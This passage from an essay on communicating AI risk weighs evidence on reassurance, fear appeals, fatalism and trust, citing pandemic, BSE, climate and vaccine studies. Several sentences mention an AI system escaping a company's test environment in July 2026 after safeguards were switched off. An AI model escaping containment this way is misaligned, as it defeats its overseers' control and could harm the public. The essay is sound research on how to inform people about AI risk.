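| Main precaution | Washing hands, avoiding crowds | Going outside | Laws, votes, company policy |
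| Who reassured people | A host they watched regularly | A senior official | Often a professor they had never heard of |

A delay of four or five days mattered in March 2020 because infections were multiplying within days. Starting to worry about AI a few days earlier doesn't make anyone safer. But a law can take years to pass and enforce, so a false assurance that the danger is "decades away" could do its damage long before any catastrophe, by delaying work on the law until it was too late to help. It could also go uncorrected for longer, because the rising death toll contradicted Hannity within weeks, while events may not contradict a false reassurance about AI in the 2030s until then.

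The precautions differ even more. If 11 percent of people stop avoiding crowds, each of them is more likely to catch the virus and pass it on, so the harm grows with every person who relaxes. A drop in support for a law may change nothing if a large majority remains, as when support falls from 75 to 64 percent, but a fall from 55 to 44 percent could defeat the bill. A reassuring column that persuades one committee chair or one company's head of safety might also matter more than one that persuades a million readers, and none of the studies looked at people in such positions.

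Television can influence collective decisions as well as private ones. Economists measure this with a persuasion rate, the share of people reached by a message who act on it and wouldn't have done so otherwise. Bursztyn and colleagues estimate a rate of 24 percent for the effect of watching Hannity rather than Carlson on whether viewers had changed their behavior by March 1. They cite estimates of 27 and 28 percent for Fox News's effect on voting in 2004 and 2008. Reassurance may therefore affect more than what people do at home. However, those voters had watched a whole channel and were choosing between parties. Menon and Zhang found that forecasts about AI and jobs made people more worried without changing the policies they wanted, which is a reason to doubt that calmer readers would want weaker laws.

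As for trust, Hannity's regular viewers chose to watch him night after night. In December 2020, Bursztyn and colleagues offered Fox News and MSNBC viewers a gift card for correctly guessing a statistic, such as the unemployment rate, and let them choose one program clip to help them. About 75 percent of the Fox viewers and 60 percent of the MSNBC viewers picked an opinion program over straight news, and raising the prize from $10 to $100 made no clear difference. Lund, by contrast, is a stranger to readers and has two sentences in one article, right after Helen Marsh's warning. The pandemic evidence applies better to a columnist or podcaster who tells a loyal audience every week that fear of AI is silly. The L'Aquila case is most like an official or a company announcing that an AI system is under control, especially before the experts have finished examining it.

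It is therefore reasonable to expect that trusted, repeated reassurance can delay precautions against AI. The estimates of days lost and deaths caused don't apply to AI, and neither does the assumption that every reader who relaxes adds to the danger.

### When the alarm is false

In February 2020 many critics of the press worried that coverage of the coronavirus was too alarming. English-language print outlets had published more than 41,000 articles mentioning the coronavirus in January, compared with about 1,800 mentioning Ebola in the first month of the 2018 outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A journalism professor told Time that the coverage also seemed more sensationalistic. Wahl-Jorgensen (2020), in *Feeling panicked about coronavirus?*, warned that reporting on new epidemics "often stokes unnecessary fear". If governments had contained the virus, as they did SARS in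 2003, that warning would now look wise.

False alarms can also make people slower to respond to the next real one. "If you cry wolf too often, people will never pay attention," an epidemiologist said in an article republished by Hep, a health magazine. Most swarms of small earthquakes, for example, end without a large one. If one swarm in 100 led to a disaster, a city that evacuated every time would do so unnecessarily 99 times out of 100, and eventually few people would leave. False reassurance can damage trust too, as it did in Britain over BSE, or mad cow disease.

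How much a false alarm costs depends on the precaution. A precaution is worth taking if

p × L > C

where *p* is the chance that it will prevent the harm, *L* is the size of the harm and *C* is the cost of the precaution. Washing hands costs so little that a weak warning was enough to justify it in February 2020. Halting the training of powerful AI models, as Helen Marsh wants, could delay new medicines and cost a great deal of money, so it needs a better-supported warning, though the harm it might prevent is also far larger. Requiring companies to test their models before release costs much less. A reader whom Lund persuades that a halt is unnecessary may still have good reason to want the tests.

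## Does alarm without reassurance make people give up?

A reporter could defend Peter Lund's closing quote as a kindness. Readers who learn only that AI may kill everyone might become fatalistic, believing that the harm will come whatever anyone does, and stop following the subject or supporting the people trying to prevent the harm. If alarm causes fatalism, "decades away" might do some good even if Lund is wrong.

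Some coverage in September 2026 gave readers reason to feel helpless. SEJ's *AI Could Possibly End Humanity. How Are Humans Supposed to Process That?* (2026) opens with the possibility of AI launching a bioweapon attack, starting a global drone war or setting off a nuclear bomb, and hardly any reader could do much about those.

The communication researcher Kim Witte developed the extended parallel process model in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992) to explain why fear appeals, messages that use a danger to persuade people to do something, sometimes fail. It is the best-known theory of how people respond to such messages. The model is a weaker argument for softening reporters' warnings than it seems.

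### How fear leads to action or avoidance

Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, describes two judgments and what follows from them:

1. People judge the threat by asking how severe it is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, they ignore the message.
2. If the threat seems serious, they judge efficacy. This has two parts: whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy).
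3. If their sense of efficacy outweighs the threat, they try to control the danger, for example by using sunscreen against skin cancer.
4. If the threat outweighs their sense of efficacy, they try to control their fear instead. They avoid thinking about the danger, deny it, or get angry at whoever seems to be manipulating them.

People respond more strongly to a greater threat. Whether they respond to the danger or to their own fear depends on their sense of efficacy, meaning how much they believe they can do to protect themselves. Someone with a moderate sense of efficacy may take more and more precautions as the threat grows, then abruptly stop when it seems insurmountable.

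Fatalism is roughly what Witte means by low efficacy, so it helps cause denial and avoidance when people see a frightening message. They may already have been fatalistic before they saw it.

Suppose Anna and Ben both read Helen Marsh's warning that AI could wipe out humanity within ten years. Each answers four questions about the threat and four about efficacy, on scales from 1 to 7. Both score 22 on threat. Anna scores 7 on efficacy because she thinks no law could restrain AI companies and nobody would listen to her anyway. Ben scores 23 because he thinks mandatory safety tests would work and belongs to a group that campaigns for them. Witte, who used the same totals in an example about AIDS and condoms, subtracted threat from efficacy. A negative result predicts avoidance and a positive one predicts action.

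| Reader | Threat | Efficacy | Efficacy minus threat | What the reader should do, according to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben, after Marsh's warning | 22 | 23 | +1 | Act |
| Anna, after Marsh's warning | 22 | 7 | −15 | Avoid or deny the danger |
| Anna, if Lund then persuades her | 6 | 7 | +1 | Ignore the matter |
| Anna, if she instead learns of a response she believes in | 22 | 23 | +1 | Act |

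Lund and the believable response improve Anna's score equally, but only the response gives her a reason to act. The subtraction gives the same result for the last two rows, so the threat score is also needed to distinguish them.

Witte first standardized both scores by measuring how far each person was from the group's average. The average person then scores zero, so about half of any group will usually count as avoiding the danger, however calm or frightened the group is. In Witte's two pilot studies with students, 19 of 39 people and 67 of 145 were classed this way. The formula can be used to compare people within a group, but not to identify the level of alarm at which readers generally give up. Witte called the results preliminary. In the smaller study, students on the action side had more favorable attitudes toward condoms but not clearly stronger intentions to use them.

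### Reassurance and efficacy

Reassurance lowers the perceived threat, whereas efficacy information tells people what can be done about the threat without making it seem smaller. Witte recommends giving a frightened audience efficacy information, so the model doesn't justify adding "decades away" to an alarming report. An accurate reassurance is still worth printing because it is true.

Witte illustrated the difference with the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident, after which European governments told people that their own reactors were safe. In a poll near two French nuclear power stations, 11 percent of people wanted information about the risk of an accident, 40 percent wanted to know how the public would be protected if one happened, and another 43 percent wanted to know about preventing accidents and the consequences of exposure to radioactivity. The governments' reassurance was therefore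 about the risk of an accident, which few of those polled wanted to know about. But the poll measured only what people wanted to know, so it can't show that the reassurance made anyone avoid the subject or that better information would have prevented this.

The response to radon, a radioactive gas that can build up in houses and cause lung cancer, shows what happens when people feel able to act but don't feel threatened. In 1988 American officials said that 80 million households should test for it. The tests were cheap and simple, but few people used them, largely because they assumed that their own homes had less radon than average. People who thought they had a serious problem were more inclined to test. A reader reassured by Lund is in much the same position as a homeowner who assumes that their radon level is below average.

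Some claims that AI can be controlled both reassure readers and give them a sense of efficacy. When Yann LeCun called AI escapes "totally preventable", he implied that better security would prevent them. A reader could conclude that they don't need to worry, or that governments should require better security. If a reporter asked LeCun who should prevent the escapes and whether anyone is making them do so, the answers would give readers information they could use.

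### Do frightening messages backfire?

Researchers have tested fear appeals since the 1950s and still disagree about them, as do public health organizations. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favors fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance believes they don't work.

Witte and Mike Allen combined more than 100 articles in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000). They concluded that strong fear appeals persuade people more than weak ones do, but also provoke more defensive reactions. *Une méta-analyse des appels à la peur* (Allen and Witte, 2004), a shortened French version, gives correlations of 0.11 to 0.15 between the strength of a fear appeal and changes in attitudes, intentions and behavior, and 0.20 between its strength and defensive reactions such as denial. People who reacted defensively were less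 likely to follow the advice. So alarm can lead some readers to act and others to avoid the subject, and an average across readers can hide both responses.

One of Allen and Witte's results doesn't fit the model very well. Frightening messages that conveyed little efficacy still persuaded people more than mild messages that conveyed equally little. Their data therefore don't support their advice to health campaigners that strong fear appeals work only if they also convey strong efficacy.

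*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples with 27,372 people in total. Compared with milder messages or none, frightening messages had an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations in the direction they recommended. The paper identified no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. In 21 samples that allowed a comparison between high and moderate fear, the extra fear made almost no difference (−0.05). That doesn't look like people abruptly giving up, but the plausible range of −0.34 to 0.24 leaves room for some harm.

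Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, used a stricter standard, accepting only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people did. Just six qualified, and in these a greater threat changed behavior only when efficacy was high.

*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022), a newer review, separated the two kinds of efficacy in 158 comparisons with 19,736 people. Fear appeals worked better when people were told that the recommended action was effective, but telling them that they were capable of it added little.

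| Review | Outcomes | Effect of a frightening message with efficacy information | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | Attitudes, intentions and behavior | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | Intentions and behavior | 0.35 (says the action works) | 0.18 |
| Peters and colleagues | Behavior | 0.31 | No clear effect |

An effect of 0.43 would put the average person who saw the message ahead of about 67 percent of the comparison group, and 0.21 would put them ahead of about 58 percent.

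### Why the reviews disagree

The reviews' findings differ less than the researchers' opinions do. Even the strictest review doesn't show that alarm makes people give up. If threat has no effect without efficacy, a frightening message that lacks efficacy achieves nothing, but it also does no harm large enough for six studies to detect.

Part of the remaining disagreement comes from studies measuring different outcomes. People's intentions are easier to change than their behavior. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the 54 measured behavior, and in that study a fear appeal did not change how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

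The reviews also treat missing efficacy information differently. Tannenbaum and colleagues compared messages that contained an efficacy statement with messages that didn't, mostly from different experiments. But people who see a message without the statement can already know what to do. A smoker who sees a picture of a diseased lung doesn't need to be told that quitting would help. The effect of 0.21 is therefore based on many people who already had a sense of efficacy.

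Efficacy mattered much more when researchers varied it within one experiment. Bigsby and Albarracín found 19 such comparisons, in which adding efficacy information to a frightening message improved intentions and behavior by 0.79 standard deviations. Tannenbaum and colleagues list an experiment by Wong and Cappella in which a more frightening message had an effect of 0.81 on people who also saw an efficacy statement and −0.01 on those who didn't, with nearly 280 people in each group.

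Few readers of Marsh's warning know of anything they could do about AI that is comparable to quitting smoking. They are more like the people in Wong and Cappella's second group, so a bare warning of extinction would probably achieve less than health messages do on average.

Telling readers that nothing will work may be worse than not mentioning efficacy. In a small study of messages about bulimia, Smalec and Klingle told some people that talking to someone about the problem would be easy and told others that it would be hard. The more frightening message had an effect of 1.40 in the first group and −0.60 in the second, with only 22 people in each. Bigsby and Albarracín found no reliable harm from discouraging statements overall, but few researchers have tested them, probably because it seems unethical to make people feel helpless about their health. Journalists do something similar when they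 describe AI's impact as unavoidable, and João Magalhães and Rik Smit found that three newspapers did so repeatedly.

Most of this research is about health, but extinction from AI is more like an environmental problem, which no individual can solve. The 11 comparisons on environmental and social topics in Bigsby and Albarracín's review had an average effect of 0.06, the smallest of any topic. Tannenbaum and colleagues put the effect for such topics at 0.24, but they also counted attitudes. In their review, fear appeals had an effect of 0.43 when they recommended doing something once, such as getting vaccinated, and 0.21 when they recommended doing it repeatedly. An alarming article may therefore be better at getting people to sign a petition than at getting them to attend meetings regularly.

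News readers who already know about a danger may hardly respond to another warning. In *Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?*, about 370 people read either a more or a less threatening article. The more threatening article raised readers' sense of threat by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. It neither encouraged nor discouraged precautions, as the two groups' intentions to take them were almost identical (57.99 against 58.12).

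### Alarm and hope in climate news

Climate journalists have argued about "doomism" for years, and climate researchers have tested some of the claims. In a 2024 study of 59,440 people in 63 countries, Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues compared 11 ways of encouraging action on climate change. Gloomy information meant to arouse negative emotions increased people's willingness to share climate information more than any other method. None of the methods got people to do more of a tedious screen task that paid for real trees, and several made them do less.

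The difference between the sharing and task results is a reason not to treat shares as a sign of commitment, but it is weak evidence of fatalism. Sharing a post takes a second and the task took effort, so the results would probably have diverged even if nobody had lost hope. Some people may also have been tired or bored after reading the material.

Alyssa Sinclair and colleagues worked with journalists from The Associated Press and the Tampa Bay Times to rewrite real climate headlines and opening sentences. The crisis version of one story said that climate change "threatens to destroy Alaska village". The opportunity version said that Alaska villagers were adapting, but it did not deny the threat. According to the Center for Media at Risk's *How Climate News Framing Impacts Readers*, both versions made people more willing to read and share the stories. People remembered the opportunity versions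 better, but gave more money after reading the crisis versions.

The donations are hard to reconcile with the idea that alarm makes people give up. However, the researchers let people donate right after reading about a village falling into the sea, which gave them an easy way to respond even if the article never mentioned one. A reader of Marsh's warning usually has no such option, so an experiment that measures donations may make alarm without reassurance look more useful than it is.

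The opportunity versions are also a better model than Lund's quote for anyone who wants to write hopefully. They describe people responding to a danger, which is the aim of "solutions journalism", whereas Lund says that there is little to respond to. *A New Journalism for a New Climate* (2025) compares several solutions stories with stories about problems and with an unrelated control story, a design that would also suit research on AI coverage. Without the control, researchers couldn't tell whether solutions stories encourage people or problem stories discourage them.

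### Extinction, jobs and children

The most direct test of what people find motivating in messages about AI comes from campaigners. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, who work for the Seismic Foundation, the communications agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, believe that AI could cause human extinction and want the public to demand regulation. But in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), they argue that talking about extinction is a poor way to get people to do so.

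An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, people saw four random messages and chose the most and least compelling, thinking of actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, while those about inequality, mental health and existential risk did worse, with existential risk last. According to the paper's summary, existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in the results it was second to last in some groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

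This method ranks messages without measuring how well any of them works. Jobs could have come first and another theme last whether all 18 messages would have persuaded people to sign a petition or none would have, and nobody in the test had to sign anything. Each theme also had only three messages, so one unpopular message about AI as a therapist dragged down the whole mental health theme. Based on this test, campaigners who can send only one message should probably choose jobs over extinction, at least if their wording resembles the wording tested. The test took place nearly a year before Jacob Coxon's resignation, so the ranking may have changed since.

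Nor does a low ranking mean that people felt fatalistic. Someone might reject an extinction message because they don't believe it, because it seems remote, or because they believe it and think nothing can be done. Only the last is fatalism. In Witte's terms, the first two readers perceive little threat and the third has little sense of efficacy, so they would need different information. (The gap between stated fear and action in polls has the same ambiguity.)

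Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for why extinction messages are weak: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. The test measured none of these. The researchers also concede that early warnings of mortal danger moved people like themselves to act, but suggest that such people are unusual.

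The claim about death has some support in Tannenbaum and colleagues' review, though they didn't think so. Among outcomes measured on the same day, messages containing the word "death" had an average effect of 0.16, compared with 0.34 for other messages. The reviewers treated the two effects as equal because their plausible ranges overlapped, one ending at 0.27 and the other starting at 0.25. But ranges can overlap slightly even when a difference is statistically significant, and a direct comparison suggests that chance would produce a gap this large only about 2 percent of the time. Mentioning death may well weaken a message, although the messages that mentioned it still moved people in the intended direction on average. The two groups of messages also covered different subjects, which could explain the gap.

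People who read about extinction don't seem to deny the risk straight away, either. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, frightening headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe to the people who read them.

The campaigners' focus groups provide better evidence of helplessness about jobs, the theme that did best. People cared a great deal about losing work to AI but rarely connected this to politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain. In the campaigners' earlier research in five countries, respondents described technological change as something that happens to them. These people seem to take the threat seriously without believing in a collective response, and a message could rank first in the survey without changing that.

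### Measuring fatalism about AI

To find out whether alarm causes fatalism, researchers would have to ask about efficacy separately from threat. Three questions would cover most of what they need to know about efficacy: whether anything governments or companies could do would substantially reduce the risk, whether ordinary people could get them to do it, and whether the respondent would join in. Someone who answers no to the first is a fatalist about AI, while someone who answers yes to the first but no to the second is pessimistic about politics, which calls for different evidence. If researchers asked these questions before and after people read a warning, and compared the answers with those of people who read something else, they could tell whether the warning lowered readers' sense of efficacy or only revealed how low it already was.

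Readers who doubt that they can influence AI companies, or that proposed safeguards would work, are sometimes right. A single voter has very little influence over an AI company, and experts disagree about which safeguards would work. A reporter who tried to keep readers hopeful by writing that safety tests will solve the problem would be giving them another false reassurance. Bigsby and Albarracín's result suggests that, for AI, evidence about whether a proposal would work is more useful than telling readers how easy it is to email a senator.

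The invented report mentions a response, Marsh's call to halt the training of more powerful models, but doesn't help readers judge it. The reporter could add two sentences: "A bill before Congress would require companies to let outside experts test new models before release. Supporters say the tests would catch dangerous abilities early, while critics say a capable model could hide them." Readers would then know about a pending decision and have a reason to doubt that the bill would be enough.

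## What does reassurance do to trust?

A reporter who mentions that a safety test could miss a dangerous model gives readers a reason to trust the test less. Companies, officials and journalists often leave out such limitations because they expect to lose trust by admitting them. Experiments suggest that admitting limitations usually reduces trust only slightly, and that vague reassurance can reduce it more.

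The effect depends on who or what readers are being asked to trust, because one article can raise trust in some and lower it in others. Helen Marsh's warning gives readers a reason to distrust the company she left. Peter Lund's remark that chatbots can't reliably book a train ticket doesn't repair that trust, because it makes the company's product sound weak without making the company sound careful. A reader could finish the article calmer about AI, suspicious of the company and impressed by Lund. If a chatbot shut down a hospital's computers a month later, the same reader might lose trust in Lund, the reporter who introduced him as "other experts", or AI researchers in general.

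### "Beef is safe"

The best-known case of reassurance destroying trust is the British government's handling of bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. Vets identified BSE in 1986, and scientists at first expected it to behave like scrapie, a sheep disease that isn't known to infect people. The government banned the riskiest parts of cattle from human food in case the scientists were wrong, and repeatedly told the public that beef was safe. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a burger in front of the cameras. On March 20, 1996, the government announced that BSE had probably infected people.

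The official BSE Inquiry, led by the judge Lord Phillips, concluded in its *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) that officials did not hide the growing knowledge about BSE, which cast doubt on the comparison with scrapie. But they never told the public that their view of the danger to people had changed. Some also called beef safe without explaining that its safety depended on the precautions, so people concluded that BSE could not infect them. The inquiry considered that impression a significant reason the public felt betrayed in 1996.

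According to the Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized ‘Mad Cow’ Illness, Report Says*, the inquiry found that ministers and civil servants hadn't deliberately lied. But they had followed a policy of "sedation", reassuring the public to prevent panic and protect beef exports, and the inquiry judged this a mistake.

Officials who said "beef is safe" often left out a condition, which was that slaughterhouses had to remove the brain and spinal cord. If officials had stated it, people would have known that somebody thought those parts might be dangerous, and could have asked whether slaughterhouses were really removing them. Claims about AI can leave out a similar condition. A company that calls a model safe may mean that it is safe with its safeguards on, and OpenAI's engineers had switched some of those off before the escape of July 2026.

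The inquiry's judgment about betrayal is plausible, but it rests on documents and testimony rather than measurements of trust. The public was also reacting to a fatal disease and to the government's commercial motive. Some people would probably have felt betrayed when officials turned out to be wrong, even if those officials had stated every condition.

### Sandman's advice

In *Alerting and Reassuring*, Peter Sandman called over-reassurance "a virtually universal problem in risk communication". Sandman is a consultant known for the formula "risk = hazard + outrage", in which, roughly, hazard is how much harm a danger does and outrage is how upset people are about it. Sandman and Jody Lanard drew up 25 recommendations for communicating in a crisis, which begin with not over-reassuring, putting reassuring information in subordinate clauses, and erring on the alarming side.

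Sandman's advice about clauses would reverse the order of the usual AI story. The invented report ends with Lund's view, unqualified. A reporter following Sandman might write, "Although today's chatbots can't reliably book a train ticket, Marsh says nobody knows how to control the systems that could follow them." This sentence keeps the comforting fact but ends on the danger.

That would be good advice if Marsh were right. Sandman, in *Avoiding Failures in Risk Communications*, explained that in a real emergency people are rightly upset and need their concern to motivate them to protect themselves. The recommendations are for officials who know that the emergency is real, and Marsh and Lund disagree about whether this one is. A reporter who put every reassurance about AI in a subordinate clause would be taking Marsh's side.

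NWCPHP's *Don't Over Reassure*, a training page for public health workers, suggests that over-reassurance can backfire because people may feel that officials aren't taking their concerns seriously or aren't telling the truth. Sandman founded a program at Rutgers University that published over 80 articles and books on risk communication while he was its director, according to AIHA's *Effective Communication About Risk to People*. He became a full-time consultant in 1995, and much of his advice draws on cases. In May 2026, for instance, he wrote to a CNN reporter about how officials were handling a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship. The resulting article warned that "calm-mongering" could set off anxiety left over from COVID-19.

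Cases like these help explain how reassurance can go wrong, but they are a poor guide to how often it does, because hardly anyone writes a case study of an official who told people not to worry and was right. People remember Gummer's burger because BSE turned out to infect humans.

### Experiments on candor

Experiments support part of Sandman's argument. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) compared vague messages about vaccines with ones that openly described either good or bad features. More than 13,000 people took part, half Danes and half Americans, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*. Openness about bad features made people less willing to accept a vaccine but raised their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to accept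 a vaccine, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

Candor therefore reduced the number of people who wanted the vaccine, but the vague message didn't bring in the extra vaccinations that might have justified its vagueness. The nearest equivalent in AI is a company that announces, without details, that its systems are under control. Lund isn't vouching for his own product, so readers may judge him differently, though his "decades away" gives just as little detail.

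Distrust can also spread beyond the original subject. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35 percent said that what scientists and politicians had told them about COVID-19 had made them more skeptical of vaccines in general. Of those, about 61 percent said key information was missing, and about 91 percent blamed communication they couldn't understand. But people are often wrong about what changed their minds, and someone who already dislikes a vaccine has a motive to blame the people promoting it.

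A trial with British adults in April 2021 avoided that problem by randomly assigning people to read either a message meant to persuade them to get vaccinated or one that set out benefits, risks and uncertainties. According to a summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, readers found the balanced message no less trustworthy than the persuasive one. People with neutral or negative views of the vaccine, whom a reassuring message most needs to reach, found it slightly more trustworthy.

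Reporters may still worry that admitting uncertainty makes them look uninformed. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people in total. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the United Kingdom, tigers in India or global temperatures. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a statement that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how much they trusted the number and the people who wrote the report it came from.

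| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and a sentence about uncertainty | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The sentence lowered trust in the number by a full point and trust in the writers by about a third of a point. The range had no clear effect on either. Across all four experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, while the sentence lowered it by 0.55. The range left trust in the source essentially unchanged. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same with COVID-19 figures and 10,519 people.

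The format of the range mattered too. In the third experiment, people read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Those who also read "range between 17,000 and 215,000" trusted the figure about as much as those who saw no range, but those who read "±99,000" trusted it less. Writing "an estimated 116,000" didn't lower trust, but only because readers didn't notice that it expressed uncertainty. A reporter who writes "an estimated 5 percent chance of extinction" has probably not told readers how rough that figure is.

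In October 2019 the researchers took the test to the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about a real article on unemployment. Some read that the rate had risen to 3.9 percent, and others that it was between 3.7 and 4.1. The second group considered the figure less certain, but they trusted it just as much, along with the statisticians and the journalist. (Readers gave the statisticians 5.28 out of 7 for trustworthiness and the journalist 4.61, so even with an article this dry, they were judging the two separately.)

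All these figures describe the present or the recent past, so someone could in principle check them, for example by counting the unemployed. Nobody can check now whether AI will cause human extinction. Experts' estimates run from almost zero to 99.99 percent, and readers may take a range that wide to mean that nobody knows. The results are still a good reason to print the range of expert opinion, since readers rarely trusted anyone less for giving a range.

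A range can also protect a forecaster later. In an online experiment during the pandemic, people who had seen a range for a vaccine's safety and effectiveness lost less confidence when the results were worse than expected but still inside the range. Lund gave no such range, but an expert who says that human-level AI is probably decades away, with a one-in-ten chance of arriving within four years, could be forgiven if it arrived in three.

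### When precautions cause worry

Companies and governments also try to calm people by taking precautions. Wiedemann and Schütz (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, found that this can do the opposite. In October 2003 they gave 246 students and employees of the University of Innsbruck in Austria a text about "electrosmog", the electromagnetic fields from mobile phones and their base stations. It mentioned a debate about health risks, then reassured readers that, according to an international commission, existing exposure limits protected the public adequately. Most participants also read about one of three precautions:

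- The commission recommended keeping exposure as low as possible.
- Many local communities wanted base stations kept away from places like schools and hospitals.
- Switzerland had made its limits ten times stricter in areas where people spend long periods.

People who read about any of the precautions felt more threatened than people who didn't, although the difference for the commission's advice fell just short of statistical significance. Wiedemann and Schütz concluded that people take a precaution as a sign that the danger may be real. This makes sense, since organizations don't usually take precautions unless they think there may be a danger.

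But two of the texts may have worried people for another reason. An Austrian who learns that Switzerland has much stricter limits, or that communities are demanding safer sites, also learns that other people have or want protection that Austrians may lack. Learning this is different from hearing that one's own government has acted.

The second experiment, with 84 people, has a similar problem. It measured trust directly. People who read that many local authorities wanted residents to have a say in where base stations went had less trust that public health was protected. They also felt more threatened, but that difference could have been due to chance. The text described only a demand, so the experiment can't show that actually giving residents a say reduces trust.

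Half the participants in each experiment also read that some scientists saw substantial uncertainty about whether current protection was enough. This had no effect on any of the measured outcomes. People seem to have learned more from what others did about the risk than from what scientists said about it, though Wiedemann and Schütz thought the statement about uncertainty might have been too weak.

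Most later research has also found that precautions raise perceived risk. *Does precautionary information about electromagnetic fields trigger nocebo responses?* describes an exception, a study in which brochures about electromagnetic fields raised perceived risk whether they mentioned precautions or only other information, such as technical details. Simply raising the subject may cause some of the worry.

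If so, the effect of announcing stronger AI safeguards should depend on what people already know. Someone who has never heard of the escape from OpenAI's test environment might start to worry, while someone who has been worrying since July might be relieved. Extra worry isn't necessarily a failure, because if the danger is real, people who become more concerned after hearing about a precaution have learned something true.

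### The price of a false alarm

Alarm can damage trust as well. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention replaced a clear statement that vaccines don't cause autism with one that stressed uncertainty. The University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers showed the two versions to nearly 3,000 Americans. People who read the newer version saw vaccines as riskier, were less willing to get vaccinated and had less trust in the agency.

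The agency expressed doubt about something that scientists had largely settled, whereas the uncertainty about unemployment figures was real, so this doesn't contradict the research on those figures. Sandman advises erring on the alarming side, but he has also accused the public health establishment of being "dishonestly alarmist" about vaping, to the point that it risked scaring people into smoking instead.

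A reassurance that fails should usually damage trust more than an honest warning of something that then doesn't happen. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a reader thinks an expert is equally likely to be careful or careless. When careful experts call something safe, they are wrong 2 percent of the time, while careless experts are wrong 20 percent of the time. When careful experts warn that something could happen, it happens 10 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for careless experts.

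| What the reader has seen | Reader's belief that the expert is careful |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| One reassurance that held up | 55% |
| One reassurance that failed | 9% |
| One warning that didn't come true | 48% |
| Ten warnings that didn't come true | 28% |

With these made-up numbers, one failed reassurance damages trust more than ten false alarms, because even careful experts give many warnings that don't come true. False alarms still wear away trust, though. The result fits NWCPHP's rule of thumb that people more easily forgive a first estimate of harm that turns out too high than one that turns out too low.

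The advantage disappears if the warning was stated as a certainty. An expert who says that AI *will* wipe out humanity by 2036 should, if it doesn't happen, lose as much trust as one whose confident reassurance proved wrong. Marsh said only that it could, but people who remember her warning as a deadline may hold her to a prediction she never made. Other researchers may then find it harder to get people to listen.

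### How Americans see AI scientists

Lund and Marsh both belong to a profession that Americans view with some suspicion. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* describes research published in June 2025, in which a national sample of adults rated scientists on credibility, prudence, lack of bias, self-correction and benefit to society. They viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly on prudence, because they thought AI science was having unintended consequences. Views of AI scientists didn't significantly improve between 2024 and 2025, even as people became more familiar with AI. These views were less divided by party than views of the other scientists.

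This is a particular problem for anyone who claims that AI is under control, because believing the claim means trusting AI scientists on the very quality people doubt. The claim "decades away" depends more on the speaker's knowledge than on anyone's caution, so people may accept it more easily from the same person. The survey doesn't show whether Marsh would be more convincing than Lund. She may seem more prudent because she quit, or less so because she helped to build the systems she fears. The research also predates the autumn of 2026, when some AI researchers publicly accused their own industry of recklessness.

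Dror Walter, who led the research, thought the public's unease called for an open assessment of how well AI regulation works, including the industry's self-regulation. Judging by the experiments on vaccines and mobile phones, such openness could make people worry more about AI and trust the assessors more.

News coverage can also change how much people trust AI. In the German experiment, Silva Luna and colleagues gave readers one of two versions of an article about a medical chatbot, one about benefits and the other about harm, uncertainty and accountability. Those who read about the benefits trusted AI more. In a second experiment, 868 people read a hopeful or a worrying article about AI and labor shortages, then talked to a chatbot about devices that connect brains to computers. The hopeful article left people less afraid, and those who were less afraid rated the chatbot somewhat better,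 although the article was unrelated to the chatbot. A reassuring story about one AI system may therefore lead people to trust another a little more without good reason.

Silva Luna and colleagues varied what the articles said about AI but did not vary the speaker. To find out how much the speaker matters, researchers could attribute "human-level AI is decades away" to a company's chief executive, a professor or the reporter, and separately ask readers how much they trust each one. In Silva Luna and colleagues' study, the participants who read about the medical chatbot finished in about nine minutes on average. Measuring how a failed reassurance affects trust would take much longer, because researchers would have to question the same people again after events had proved the speaker wrong.

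## Has public concern followed the coverage?

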